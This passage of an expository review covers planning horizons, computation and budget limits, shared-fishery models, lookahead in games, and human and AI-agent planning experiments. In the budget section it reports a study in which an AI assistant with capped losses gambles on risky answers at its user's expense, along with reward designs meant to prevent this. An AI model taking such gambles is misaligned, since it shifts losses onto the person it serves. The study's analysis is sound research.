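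The possible loss depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can correct the agent. If an operator restored the original policy every 50 steps, and the agent started within ε of the best each time, the possible loss at γ = 0.99 would never exceed about 1.6ε.

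## Mathematical results on budgets and shared resources

Unlike the agents in the previous section, agents that work side by side often have to divide up computation, money or the right to draw on a shared stock such as a fishery. An agent with little computation can't look far ahead. An agent with a small budget may gamble, because it doesn't bear losses beyond that budget. Agents that draw on the same stock tend to overuse it however far ahead they look, because each gets only part of the benefit of leaving something for later.

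### Dividing computation

A planner can spend computation on looking further ahead or on taking more of its surroundings into account. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, analyse this choice for moral decisions, though nothing in the mathematics is specific to morality. Their agent models b things, counting both the people or objects it tells apart and the links between them, and looks k steps ahead. In each situation, an allocation rule picks what to model and how far to look, within a computation budget B:

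αb + βbkᵖ ≤ B.

Here αb is the part of the budget needed to represent the things, and βbkᵖ is the part needed to simulate them. α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. When the budget is large, the furthest the agent can look ahead shrinks roughly in proportion to b^(−1/p) as the number of things, b, grows. If α and β are 1, p is 2 and B is 1,000, an agent that models 10 things can look nine steps ahead. With 100 things it can look three steps ahead, and with 500 only one.

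Kanwal and colleagues chose this formula for simplicity, and it leaves out the worst case, in which the agent has to simulate every sequence of actions. With two actions at each step, the same budget then covers four steps when the agent considers 10 things and two steps when it considers 100. Such an agent can plan only a little further ahead by ignoring most of its surroundings.

In their worked example, a moderator oversees a network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Sanctioning all three reduces polarisation at first but causes a backlash later. With two steps of lookahead, sanctioning all three scores −0.088 and sanctioning only the extremists scores −0.297, so the moderator sanctions all three. With ten steps, the scores are −0.715 and −0.581, so the moderator sanctions only the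 extremists. That is also the better choice over an infinite horizon, where sanctioning all three scores about 0.32 lower.

A moderator with a long horizon makes the same mistake if it saves computation by grouping the extremists and the connector together, because it must then treat all three alike. Apparent short-sightedness may therefore come from representing the situation too coarsely, in which case looking further ahead would not help.

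Under this formula, dividing the work among several agents doesn't let any of them plan further ahead, because the depth they can reach depends only on the ratio of B to b. Ten agents with 100 units of computation and 10 things each can look three steps ahead, the same as one agent with 1,000 units and 100 things. The ten also miss any links between their separate parts. Division does help if a single agent would have to compare every combination of actions across all 100 things, since each of the ten has far fewer combinations to check.

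### What a resource is worth to a planner

Dividing resources well requires knowing what each resource is worth to each agent. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, point out that finding these values is circular. For example, a van is worth whatever extra a delivery firm can earn with it, which depends on the firm's plan, but the firm can't plan until it knows whether it will get the van.

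Dolgov and Durfee treat the division of resources and the agents' policies as unknowns in a single optimisation problem. This avoids making a separate plan for every set of resources an agent might receive, which could require 2¹⁰⁰ plans when there are 100 resources. In their tests, the method solved problems of that size in minutes. It assumes that agents don't use up the resources (vehicles, for example), that the resources are handed out once, before any agent acts, and that the agents affect each other only through the resources.

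The circularity is worse for short-sighted agents, as the machine from the first section shows. Suppose agents must bid at the start for the right to service their machines. Over 30 periods, an agent earns 210 with this right and 30 without it, so the right is worth 180. A one-step planner would bid nothing. A three-step planner would also bid nothing, because its first plan includes no service, even though it would replan after two runs and use the right well if it had it. An agent would have to look five steps ahead before a service added anything to its first plan, and even then it would bid only 10.

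Dolgov and Durfee's proposed auction could avoid this. Agents submit a description of their whole planning problem instead of a price, and the auctioneer works out the plans and the division of resources together. A short-sighted agent would get the service right as long as its description covered all 30 periods.

### Budgets that keep an agent running

Some agents have to stop when their budget runs out. A trader who runs out of money has to stop trading, and an assistant that exhausts a user's patience loses the user. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose budget grows with rewards and shrinks with losses. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. Since the budget can't go below zero, an agent with b units left counts a reward R as max(−b, R). With 10 units left,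 it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, deeply detailed one:

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with 10 units left |
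|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round and 10 units left, the assistant gives the extreme answer, because the moderate answer fails twice as often and the assistant loses the same amount whichever answer fails. The moderate answer becomes as good in the last round only when the budget reaches 50, because the assistant then loses 50 units in a very bad outcome instead of 10.

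With many rounds to come, an assistant that is shut down also loses everything it would have earned later. Suppose again that it has 10 units. At 21 units it can safely start giving moderate answers, since one dissatisfied user would still leave it with 1. It can reach 21 without risk by asking for more detail 11 times. Or it can give one extreme answer and, if that succeeds, ask for detail once. The gamble saves nine rounds, worth about 63 at 7 a round, but it carries a 5% chance of losing all later rewards, an expected loss of about 0.35 for every remaining round. The gain and the expected loss are equal at about 180 rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the assistant stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

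They prove that, in general, an agent with a small budget is cautious when the horizon is long and takes risks when it is short. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead always behaves as if it were in its last round. Starting from 10 units, it would need four extreme answers in a row to reach 50, and it would have about a 19% chance of shutdown on the way, even with a thousand rounds left.

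The agent's gamble can be bad for the person it works for. If that person bears the full loss of 100, the extreme answer is worth 4.5 to them and the moderate one is worth 7. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because the agent would count a loss of 1,000 as 10 too.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the person can reward outcomes but not actions, and they propose rewarding outcomes that only a safer action can produce. They prove that this can work if the safer action has no outcome in common with the action to avoid. In the example, raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to above 9 makes the assistant ask for more detail. That prevents the disaster, but it doesn't produce the moderate answer, which the person would prefer. If the reward for a satisfied user stays at 10, the person would have to give a positive reward for a dissatisfied user to make the assistant choose the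 moderate answer over the extreme one.

Another remedy is to lengthen the agent's horizon. The extra length required is roughly inversely proportional to how much the safer action improves the chance of survival. If the extreme answer had a 1% chance of ending the conversation instead of 5%, the break-even point in the calculation above would be about 900 rounds instead of 180. Avoiding rare disasters therefore requires the longest horizons, and an agent with limited computation may not be able to plan that far ahead.

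A larger budget also removes the incentive to choose the extreme action in the last round, so dividing a budget among many agents is risky. One agent with 100 units would choose the moderate action in its last round, while ten agents with 10 units each would all choose the extreme one. These results assume a single resource, known odds and an agent that plans perfectly, so real agents may deviate from them in either direction.

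### A fishery with one owner or several

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, give a model of a shared stock that is simple enough to solve by hand. Each year, the users catch part of the stock and the remainder grows. Suppose that

next stock = (what is left)^0.5,

in units where a stock that nobody fishes settles at 1. Each user values a catch at its logarithm, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Users discount the future by γ, which economists usually write as β.

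Take a sole owner first. If this year's stock is 1% larger, this year's catch can be about 1% larger, next year's about 0.5% larger, the one after about 0.25% larger, and so on. Counted at today's value, these gains add up to a factor of

1 + γ/2 + (γ/2)² + … = 1/(1 − γ/2).

If the owner leaves a fraction s of the stock each year, the best choice is s = γ/2, which maximizes log(1−s) + [(γ/2)/(1−γ/2)] × log s. An owner with γ = 0.9 leaves 45% of the stock, and an owner with γ = 0.5 leaves 25%.

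Now let n equally patient users share the stock. Each chooses a catch while taking the others' policies as given. A sole owner weighs what is left against the whole catch, but each of these users weighs it only against their own share of the catch. The fraction left falls to

s = γ/(2n − (n−1)γ).

Two users with γ = 0.9 leave 29%. In the long run, the stock settles at a level equal to s, which gives the following figures:

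| Users | Discount factor (γ) | Left each year | Long-run stock | Long-run total catch per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 29% | 0.29 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 14% | 0.14 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.070 |

The maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that users can take every year without shrinking the stock, is 0.25. A patient sole owner gets 99% of it, two patient rivals get 82% between them, and an impatient sole owner gets 75%. Adding a second patient user reduces the total yield as much as lowering a sole owner's γ from 0.9 to 0.58, which shortens the effective horizon from 10 years to about 2.4.

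Limited lookahead also reduces what a sole owner leaves. With γ = 0.9 and no terminal value, an owner who looks one year ahead takes everything. An owner who looks two years ahead leaves 31%, rising to 39% with three years and 43% with four. A patient owner who looks only two years ahead therefore leaves about as much as two patient rivals who look ahead forever.

More lookahead or a higher γ can bring a sole owner close to the maximum sustainable yield, but two rivals with γ just below 1 still leave only a third of the stock. To leave 45%, they would need a γ of about 1.24, which means caring more about next year's catch than this year's. Such preferences are odd, but they can still be analyzed this way. Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, show that users of a non-renewable stock can reach an equilibrium even when their discount factors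 are 1 or more.

Acting together does help. A social planner, who chooses for all users to maximise their total welfare, would have the two patient users leave 45% of the fish. Each would then catch about 0.124 a year in the long run instead of 0.103. A sole owner makes the same choice without a planner because, as Knechtel (2021) explains, the owner has no rivals to race for the fish and bears any future loss from today's catch. *Fish Wars* extends the model to coalitions of countries. If ten patient users form two groups of five and each group maximises its members' total welfare, the groups behave like two users and leave 29% instead of 8%.

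In the equilibrium above, each user looks only at the current stock, so nobody can punish anyone for last year's catch. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, lets users in the same fishery threaten to punish overfishing. The threats can make everyone better off, but repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation the threats can support. A threat can't deter a user whose planning horizon ends before the punishment starts.

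Under open access, anyone may fish. As the number of users n grows, the fraction of the stock left approaches zero, even though every user plans over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9. If anything, the model understates the resulting damage, because its stock can recover from any level above zero. A stock of 0.01 would recover to 0.56 within three years if everyone stopped fishing. Rivalry and impatience would do much more harm to a real stock that can't recover once it falls below some level.

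### When deeper lookahead helps a group

The users of the fishery look ahead without limit and still do badly. In other situations, changing how far a group's members look ahead can improve the group's result, leave it the same or make it worse. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) and *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) give examples of each outcome. In both papers, a player with k = 1 considers only their own move, and a player with k = 2 also considers one move by someone else.

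Looking further ahead can help when players gain by making the same choice. For example, suppose ten players share a road that costs 10, so each pays 1, and another road costs slightly more than 1 in total. A player who switched alone would pay more than before, so short-sighted players all stay, even though each would pay only about 0.1 if they all switched. A player who looks further ahead sees that others would follow. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that in games of this kind with n players, players who look k moves ahead pay at most n/k times the lowest possible total. With ten players, this limit falls from ten times the lowest total at k = 1 to twice the lowest total at k = 5.

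They find that looking ahead also helps in auctions for advertising slots on search pages. Short-sighted bidding can settle on an arbitrarily poor allocation of slots. If bidders look one reply ahead and assume the worst about who replies, every stable outcome gives the best slots to the advertisers who value clicks most. This holds when bidders use a common strategy that protects them from being undercut by the advertiser one slot above.

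Sometimes looking ahead benefits society at the players' expense. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 1 minus their total output. If each responds only to the other's current output, both settle at 1/3. With a look-ahead of k = 2, each firm produces more because it expects its rival to cut back in response. Both end up at 3/8, which is 12.5% more. The total benefit to firms and consumers rises by 5.5%, but each firm's profit falls by about 16%. Looking further ahead than k = 2 brings no additional gain, and in the limit output is 10.9% above the short-sighted level. Consumers benefit from each firm's attempt to crowd out the other. If fishing boats behaved the same way, the extra catch would reduce the fish stock.

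Groenland and Schäfer consider travellers who enter a simple road network one after another, with the same origin and destination, where extra traffic never makes a road faster. If no traveller is ever indifferent between two routes, every lookahead depth k leads to the same pattern of traffic, and no traveller can do better by switching routes. Lookahead can affect only who gets the fastest route, and the first traveller is sure of getting it only by anticipating everyone else.

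If there are ties, full lookahead can lead to an unstable outcome. In an example by Groenland and Schäfer, two people can each take a metro that needs 6 minutes or share the only bicycle. The bicycle takes 3 minutes for one rider and 5 for two, followed by a walk of 1 minute on a short path or 2 on a scenic one. If the first person takes the bicycle, the second needs 6 minutes either by metro or by bicycle and the short path, and so is indifferent. They might share the bicycle if the first person plans to take the short path, but take the metro if the first person plans to take the scenic one. Anticipating this, the first person takes the scenic path and arrives in 5 minutes instead of 6. This is unstable because once the second person is on the metro, the first would rather take the short path and arrive in 4. The problem doesn't arise if the travellers are short-sighted, or if the metro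 is slightly faster, so that the second person always prefers it to sharing.

A moderate amount of lookahead can be worse than either none or a lot. In the nine-player version of an example by Groenland and Schäfer, players choose in turn between two services, R and S. R costs each user 9 divided by the number of users. S costs 10 for a single user and 2 each for two or more. If players consider only their own move (k = 1), the first chooses R because 9 is less than 10, the others join, and everyone pays 1. If they consider two, three or four moves, they expect R to cost them at least 2.25, so they all choose S and pay 2. If they consider five or more (k ≥ 5), they see that R will cost at most 1.80 and choose it.

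The worst case in Mirrokni and colleagues arises because each player misjudges the other. Two players each choose B, T or G, and each player's payoff is what their choice adds to the group's total. The total is 12 if both choose B and κ if both choose G, where κ can be arbitrarily large. The best reply to B is T, and the best reply to T or G is G, so players who take turns and look only one move ahead soon both choose G. A player who looks two moves ahead (k = 2) expects the other to answer B with T, which would give the first player a payoff of 6. Choosing T would give 4 and choosing G would give 5, so the player chooses B. The other player reasons the same way, and the group gets 12 instead of κ. Each wrongly expects the other to look only one move ahead. The failure also depends on players counting only the payoff after the last move they foresee. Mirrokni and colleagues report good guarantees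 for games of this kind if players also count payoffs along the way.

In large economies, foresight can make the future harder to predict. Islah and Light (2025), in *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, simulate agents who forecast variables such as interest rates for a fixed number of periods and assume those variables stay constant afterwards. Agents with more foresight adjust more to the changes they expect, which makes the variables fluctuate more. Forecast errors therefore grow at first as the horizon lengthens, but must eventually shrink as the agents approach perfect foresight.

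### Patience and ownership

Agents also differ in how much they care about the future, and whether patience benefits them depends on ownership. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) showed that when households have different discount factors, the most patient household comes to own all the capital.

A household adds to its capital when γ(1 + r) is above 1 and runs it down when it is below 1, where γ is the household's discount factor and r is the return on capital. As capital accumulates, the return falls until only the most patient household still wants to hold any. If that household has γ = 0.95, the return settles at about 5.3%. A household with γ = 0.90 would need a return of about 11.1% to keep its capital, so it chooses to spend all of it and then lives on its wages.

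Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in a version of this economy where households can't borrow, the most patient one owns everything after a finite time, as the economist Frank Ramsey had conjectured. They also proved that this outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But Bouché and Pakhnin show in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient households can also hold capital in the long run when new households keep arriving with none.

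In *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, Borissov and Pakhnin find that when an exhaustible resource has private owners, the discount factor of the most patient agents determines how fast the economy uses it up. If the public owns the resource and votes on extraction, the median discount factor determines the rate. Private ownership therefore leads to faster long-run growth unless the most patient agents are a majority, but it also leads to more inequality. Public ownership may lead to faster growth if inequality slows growth.

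When a planner acts for people with different discount factors, the best plan can be one that none of them would choose. In an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it in any year, which leaves each of them with a $1 million loss that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year each afterwards. Alice, with discount factor γ = 2/3, wants to expand now, while Bob, with γ = 1/3, never wants to. Their combined discounted value is $13.0 million if they expand now and $13.5 million if they never do. The best plan is to wait two years and then expand, for $14.1 million, because the delay reduces Bob's discounted loss much more than Alice's discounted gain.

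The planner has to remember how many years have passed. If it restarts the calculation each year with full weight on both owners, it concludes each time that waiting two more years is best, so it never expands. Like the tenant in the previous section who never leaves the flat, it does worse because it replans, even though its forecasts are correct.

Becker's result depends on savers keeping what they save. It fails under open access, because anyone can catch the fish that a patient user leaves. Suppose that a user with γ = 0.9 shares the fishery with one whose γ is 0.5. The patient user takes 23% of the stock each year, the impatient one takes 57%, and 19% is left. In the long run, the patient user catches about 0.045 a year, less than half of what they would catch alongside an equally patient rival. The impatient user catches 0.110, compared with 0.061 alongside an equally impatient rival.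 Joosten (2011) also finds, in another model of a shared resource, that the less patient user exploits the more patient one if their patience differs enough.

If the two users held the only rights to the fishery and could trade them, the patient one could buy the other out. A sole owner with γ = 0.9 would eventually catch 0.248 a year, enough to pay the impatient user more than 0.110 every year and keep more than 0.045. Under open access, the patient user cannot buy exclusive use of the fishery, because anyone else can start fishing as soon as the impatient user leaves.

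## Experiments with people

People in laboratory experiments plan only a few steps ahead, but many of their most expensive mistakes come from misjudging the delayed effects of their own earlier actions. An experimenter can separate these causes more easily than someone observing a real firm or fishery. Sessions usually last an hour or two and players collect all their winnings at the end, regardless of which move earned them, so impatience can explain little of what goes wrong. For the same reason, these experiments reveal almost nothing about how people weigh next year's income against this year's.

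### How far ahead people plan

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a planning task with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. Volunteers started from a random box and had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences. In half of the rounds, volunteers had to enter the whole sequence before making any move, so they could not see the result of one move before choosing the next.

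A few of the moves brought a large loss, which was 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. The largest gain was always 140. In one three-move problem, a path started with the large loss, went on to the large gain and ended with a small loss of 20. The best path that avoided the large loss came to −20 in every group:

| Large loss | Total through the loss | Total avoiding it | Price of avoiding it |
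|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | 50 | −20 | 70 |

When the loss was 70 and the problem was only three moves long, people usually accepted the loss to reach the gain that followed. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

Huys and colleagues compared several models of how the volunteers chose. A model that works through every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which predicted 91%, assumes that people may stop exploring a sequence at any point, but are especially likely to stop just after a large loss and then ignore whatever follows it. Of the 46 volunteers, 40 showed this pattern, which the researchers call pruning. People pruned as much when it reduced their winnings as when it did not. They also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily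 as equal gains, but pruning remained after the researchers accounted for this.

Shallow planning explains this result best. A constant chance of stopping at each step has the same average effect as a discount factor, so someone who often stops early at random will look impatient even if they value every point equally. But ordinary discounting would not make people stop more often after large losses.

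The volunteers also made a mistake unrelated to pruning. From one box, they could lose 20 points to reach a second box, from which the large gain was one move away. With only one move left, they could not go on to collect that gain, and the other key would have won them 20 points. They still chose the loss about 40% of the time. The one-step planner with crude terminal values made the same kind of error when it serviced the machine in the last period.

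Pruning can still be a sensible use of limited thought. In a three-move problem, ignoring everything that follows an early large loss nearly halves the work, and for the group with losses of 140 it never led to a worse result. But people did not prune less when pruning did lead to worse results. In other tasks they seem to adjust their effort better. Chess players think for longer when further computation is more valuable, according to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* makes a similar case with a phone game in which players trace a path through a grid to collect gems and may not cross any point twice. Going to the nearest gem solves some of the puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan for as many as eight gems.

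Practice also lengthens people's plans. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. The game is simpler than chess, which makes planning depth easier to estimate, but complex enough that a good player can go on planning deeper. The study found that more expert players planned further ahead. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes co-author Wei Ji Ma as saying that even fairly modest practice can deepen a person's planning. The researchers inferred depth by fitting a search model to the players' moves, so the estimates depend on how well that model separates looking further ahead from judging positions better.

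Beginners may hardly look ahead at all. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, ran studies with more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. In one study, 238 people judged from the rules alone whether a game would favour the player who moved first. The best model of their judgements simulates about six complete games. It chooses each move by looking one step ahead at how far the move advances the player's goal or blocks the opponent's. This model accounted for 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgements, about as much as any model could, given the noise in the data. A version that searched about five steps ahead and evaluated positions in a more sophisticated way accounted for 65%.

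These beginners imagined games through to the end, and their rules of thumb for judging a move worked as a rough terminal value, so they were not myopic in the sense of counting only the next reward. Their judgements were also reasonably good. In the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could work out the correct answer, that answer accounted for 62% of the variation in what people expected. The one-step model needs about 500 times fewer evaluations of positions than the five-step one, which is probably a good trade-off for someone deciding whether a new game is worth playing.

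### Orders already on the way

Unlike the planning tasks, where a move took effect at once, the beer distribution game has a delay. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes a version in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they use their own stock to fill the orders they receive, and they order more beer from the next player up the chain, which takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes a customer costs $1. The players try to keep the team's total cost low, but they may not discuss their plans.

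Customers bought four cases of beer a week until week 5, when they began buying eight, and demand never changed again. This one change disrupted the whole supply chain. Retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. Stocks ran out, and then far too much beer arrived. The average team's costs were $2,028, against a benchmark of $204. The benchmark is the cost of following a simple ordering rule with the right settings and no more information than the players had. It is not the lowest possible cost, which was too hard to compute.

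Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players in those games included students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and business executives. Results tended to be slightly worse in the discarded games, so excluding them, if anything, makes the players look better in the comparison.

The same rule, with different settings, also describes what the players did:

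order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order).

Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of outstanding orders that the player takes into account. The best value for both is 1. The players' β averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two thirds of their outstanding orders into account.

Suppose a player is 30 cases short, corrects two thirds of any shortfall each week and waits three weeks for a delivery. If the player ignores what is already on order (β = 0), the shortfall looks the same every week, and the player orders 20 extra cases three times, or 60 in all. A player who counts everything on order (β = 1) orders 20 extra cases, then about 7, then about 2. One factory manager behaved almost exactly like the player who ignores what is on order. The manager's orders reached 50 cases a week,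 and they ended up with 69 cases in stock when customers were buying eight a week.

Sterman calls this a misperception of feedback, meaning that people fail to see how their earlier decisions shape their current situation. After the game, he asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a curve that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell sharply. They blamed customers for their losses, and many thought better forecasts of demand would have helped.

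A wrong model therefore explains how people play the beer game better than shallow planning does. A player who believed in the wave and planned ten weeks ahead would have prepared carefully for something that was never going to happen. The benchmark rule does not look ahead explicitly. Like the program that counts two runs and then services the machine, it does well because it keeps track of the right things.

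The players may have over-ordered because they did not trust the others to deliver, but that would not explain why Sterman had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with no other players. In that experiment, one person made the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with perfect information and no time limit. A rule of the same kind accounted for 85% of the variation in those decisions, and people again produced large cycles that nothing outside the economy had caused.

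*The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) describes an even simpler case, in which high-school students used a simulator to try to bring a drinker's blood alcohol up to a set level. On average, they overshot it by 86%. They chose each drink based on the current blood level and neglected the alcohol still in the stomach. Most people have some experience with drinking or drinkers, so it is doubtful that experience alone corrects the error.

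Each player in the beer game staked only $1, and the team with the lowest costs took the pot. Sterman points to other experiments in which larger rewards did not improve decisions and sometimes made them worse. He also compares the game with American industry between 1947 and 1987, when the output of materials varied more around its trend (a standard deviation of 10.0%) than the output of consumer goods did (6.2%). The resemblance is suggestive, but many things besides misjudged orders cause business cycles. As Sterman says, managers don't forget what they have ordered. He thinks the problem in real markets is more likely that each firm knows its own pending investments but not its competitors', so nobody can work out the total.

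### Sole owners of a fishery

Overfishing in a shared fishery is weak evidence of short-sightedness, because the users compete for the stock. In the previous section's fishery model, two users who look ahead forever still leave far less of the stock than a sole owner would. An experimenter can remove this competition by giving one person the whole fishery. Any overfishing is then probably due to the owner's misjudgement.

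In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Moxnes had 83 people each manage the same simulated fish stock alone, starting before anyone had fished it. Most came from Norway's fishing industry, and the group included boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers. On average they built 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level.

Moxnes's later account of the experiment suggests how this happened. The owners' behaviour fitted a simple rule of buying more boats as long as profits were growing. Profits were large and still rising when expansion should have stopped, and information about the growth of the fish was uncertain. The extra boats remained after the owner discovered the mistake, just as the beer on order did. Moxnes attributes the result to a misperception of feedback, and rivalry cannot explain it. It is harder here to tell a wrong model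 from shallow planning, because someone who follows last year's profits also isn't looking ahead.

Moxnes got a similar result on land. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (1996), he asked people to set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier overgrazing had left little lichen. They all allowed too much grazing.

But people who misjudge a resource don't always take too much. Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, gave each of 121 people a stock of 1,000 units and 100 chances to take some of it. They presented the task as saving units in an account, without mentioning fish. If x units were left after a decision, the stock grew by

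1.5x(1 − x/1,000)

before the next one. Growth is greatest at 500 units, where it produces a maximum sustainable yield of 375. The best plan is to take 500 units at once, 375 on each of the next 98 occasions and the remaining 875 at the end, for a total of 38,125. Someone who counted only the next reward would take all 1,000 units immediately and end the game with less than 3% of that.

Hey and colleagues varied what people knew. Some had a tool that showed how the stock would grow after any decision they were considering. Some saw the true size of the stock, while others saw an estimate that could be up to 25% too high or too low.

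| Growth tool | True stock size | People | Average share of the best total | People who mostly kept the stock too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 87% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 35 | 73% | 49% |
| No | Yes | 31 | 66% | 65% |
| No | No | 30 | 40% | 90% |

The people who knew least were much too cautious. On average they left 932 units after their first decision. A stock of that size grows by only about 95 units, so anyone who kept it there would collect about a quarter of the maximum sustainable yield. Hey and colleagues suggest that some people thought growth increased linearly with the stock. On that assumption, leaving nearly everything in place looks like a good investment.

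This is strong evidence that people had a wrong model of the task, and it counts against both impatience and myopia. The experiment had no interest rate and lasted about an hour, and people received their money, about €11 on average, at the end. At the final decision, they saw a message that they could take nothing afterwards, and 47 of the 121 still left part of the stock behind. Much of the loss was avoidable. Hey and colleagues tested a rule that lowers the stock by a tenth at a time as long as growth keeps rising, then backs up and continues in smaller steps. The rule uses no advance information about growth, and it earned 98.6% of the best total, while people with the same information earned 66%.

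The few disasters had a different cause, which was error in the estimate of the stock. Three people who had the growth tool but not the true stock size wiped out the stock within their first 19 decisions, because they took more than was actually there while staying within the estimate. Better planning would have helped them only if they had allowed for that error.

Moxnes's boat owners may have erred in the opposite direction because they had to buy boats. In the experiment by Hey and colleagues, someone who had taken too much could usually stop and let the stock recover. An owner who misjudged the fish stock still had the boats, and so had a reason to keep using them.

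### Costs that last and costs that don't

When several people share a resource, rivalry is again a factor, and its effects are easy to mistake for short-sightedness. *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons* (Herr, Gardner and Walker, 1995) separates the costs that users impose on one another now from those they leave for later. It models groundwater, where each user's pumping lowers the water table and makes pumping more expensive for everyone.

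Students ordered tokens over ten rounds, and each token anyone ordered raised the cost of tokens by one cent for the whole group. In one version, the cost returned to its starting level after every round. In the other, it carried over to the next round, so an order in round 1 made all nine later rounds more expensive.

Herr and colleagues first calculated what selfish players would do if they planned perfectly. With temporary costs, two such players would order 21 tokens each per round, although 17 each would be best for the pair, and they would earn about 94% of the best possible total. Five players sharing a resource of similar value would earn 79%. With lasting costs, the best plan for two players is to order six tokens each per round. Selfish players would instead race to buy while tokens were cheap, ordering about 34 each in the first round, 16 in the second, 8 in the third, and none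 from the seventh round on. They would earn 76% of the best possible total.

The players in this race look all ten rounds ahead and buy early only because they have a rival. The same payoffs imply that if both ignored the later rounds completely, they would each order about 41 tokens in the first round and earn about 67% of the best total. Rivalry alone lowers their earnings by 24 percentage points, and short-sightedness would lower them by another nine.

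In the experiment, pairs with lasting costs came close to the predicted 76% on average. Far-sighted rivalry alone can explain that figure, so the result isn't evidence that the students were myopic. It doesn't prove that they were far-sighted either, because the average could combine players who raced too hard with others who held back. The average also comes from only three pairs at a time, playing two series of ten rounds.

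When costs were temporary, groups of two and five students fell well below the 94% and 79%, respectively, predicted for selfish players. A short planning horizon can't explain this, because their orders had no effect on later costs. They presumably misjudged how their orders affected costs within the round. Experience helped them more than it did when costs lasted. This fits the beer game, where players found it hard to learn from mistakes whose effects arrived late.

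Lasting costs also seem to limit what a group can gain by cooperating. In *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons through Cooperation* (1997), markets of two to five "firms" harvested a shared resource. Cooperation restrained their harvests and so raised the number of firms that would be best for society, but only when the costs they imposed on each other did not last. The firms showed little tendency to exhaust the resource, even when the stock started low.

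Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2016) found that groups cooperated about equally well, on average, to reduce pollution whether it accumulated or did harm once and then disappeared. But cooperation appeared to deteriorate once a lot of pollution had built up, so a group that puts off acting may find it harder to act together later.

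## Experiments with AI agents on long tasks

AI agents that choose one move at a time fall into traps they could have avoided by looking a little further ahead. The best evidence comes from small tests in which researchers changed little besides the planning method. Simulated businesses are closer to real work, and AI agents have bankrupted many of them. But a planning horizon that was clearly too short appears in the logs of those runs less often than forgotten facts, untested beliefs and plans the agent never carried out.

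### Finding a path through a network of facts

In the question-answering test by Wang and colleagues, the agent follows links through a network of facts. It has information on where every link leads, and a path to the answer always exists, so missing information can't explain its failures. Questions in one of the three sets usually take one or two moves, and those in another take two to four.

The experiment compared FLARE with three other ways of choosing the next move. The step-by-step agent took the link with the best score. Beam search kept eight partial paths. Shallow lookahead followed each link two moves deep and added up the same scores along the way.

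FLARE begins each decision by asking a language model for up to eight moves worth considering. It then runs 16 simulations of up to three moves each, mostly following moves that have scored well so far but sometimes trying ones it has rarely explored. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with others. If a path closely resembles one that already has a score, FLARE reuses that score. A move's value is the average score of the paths that include it. The agent takes the opening move with the highest value, then plans again from its new position.

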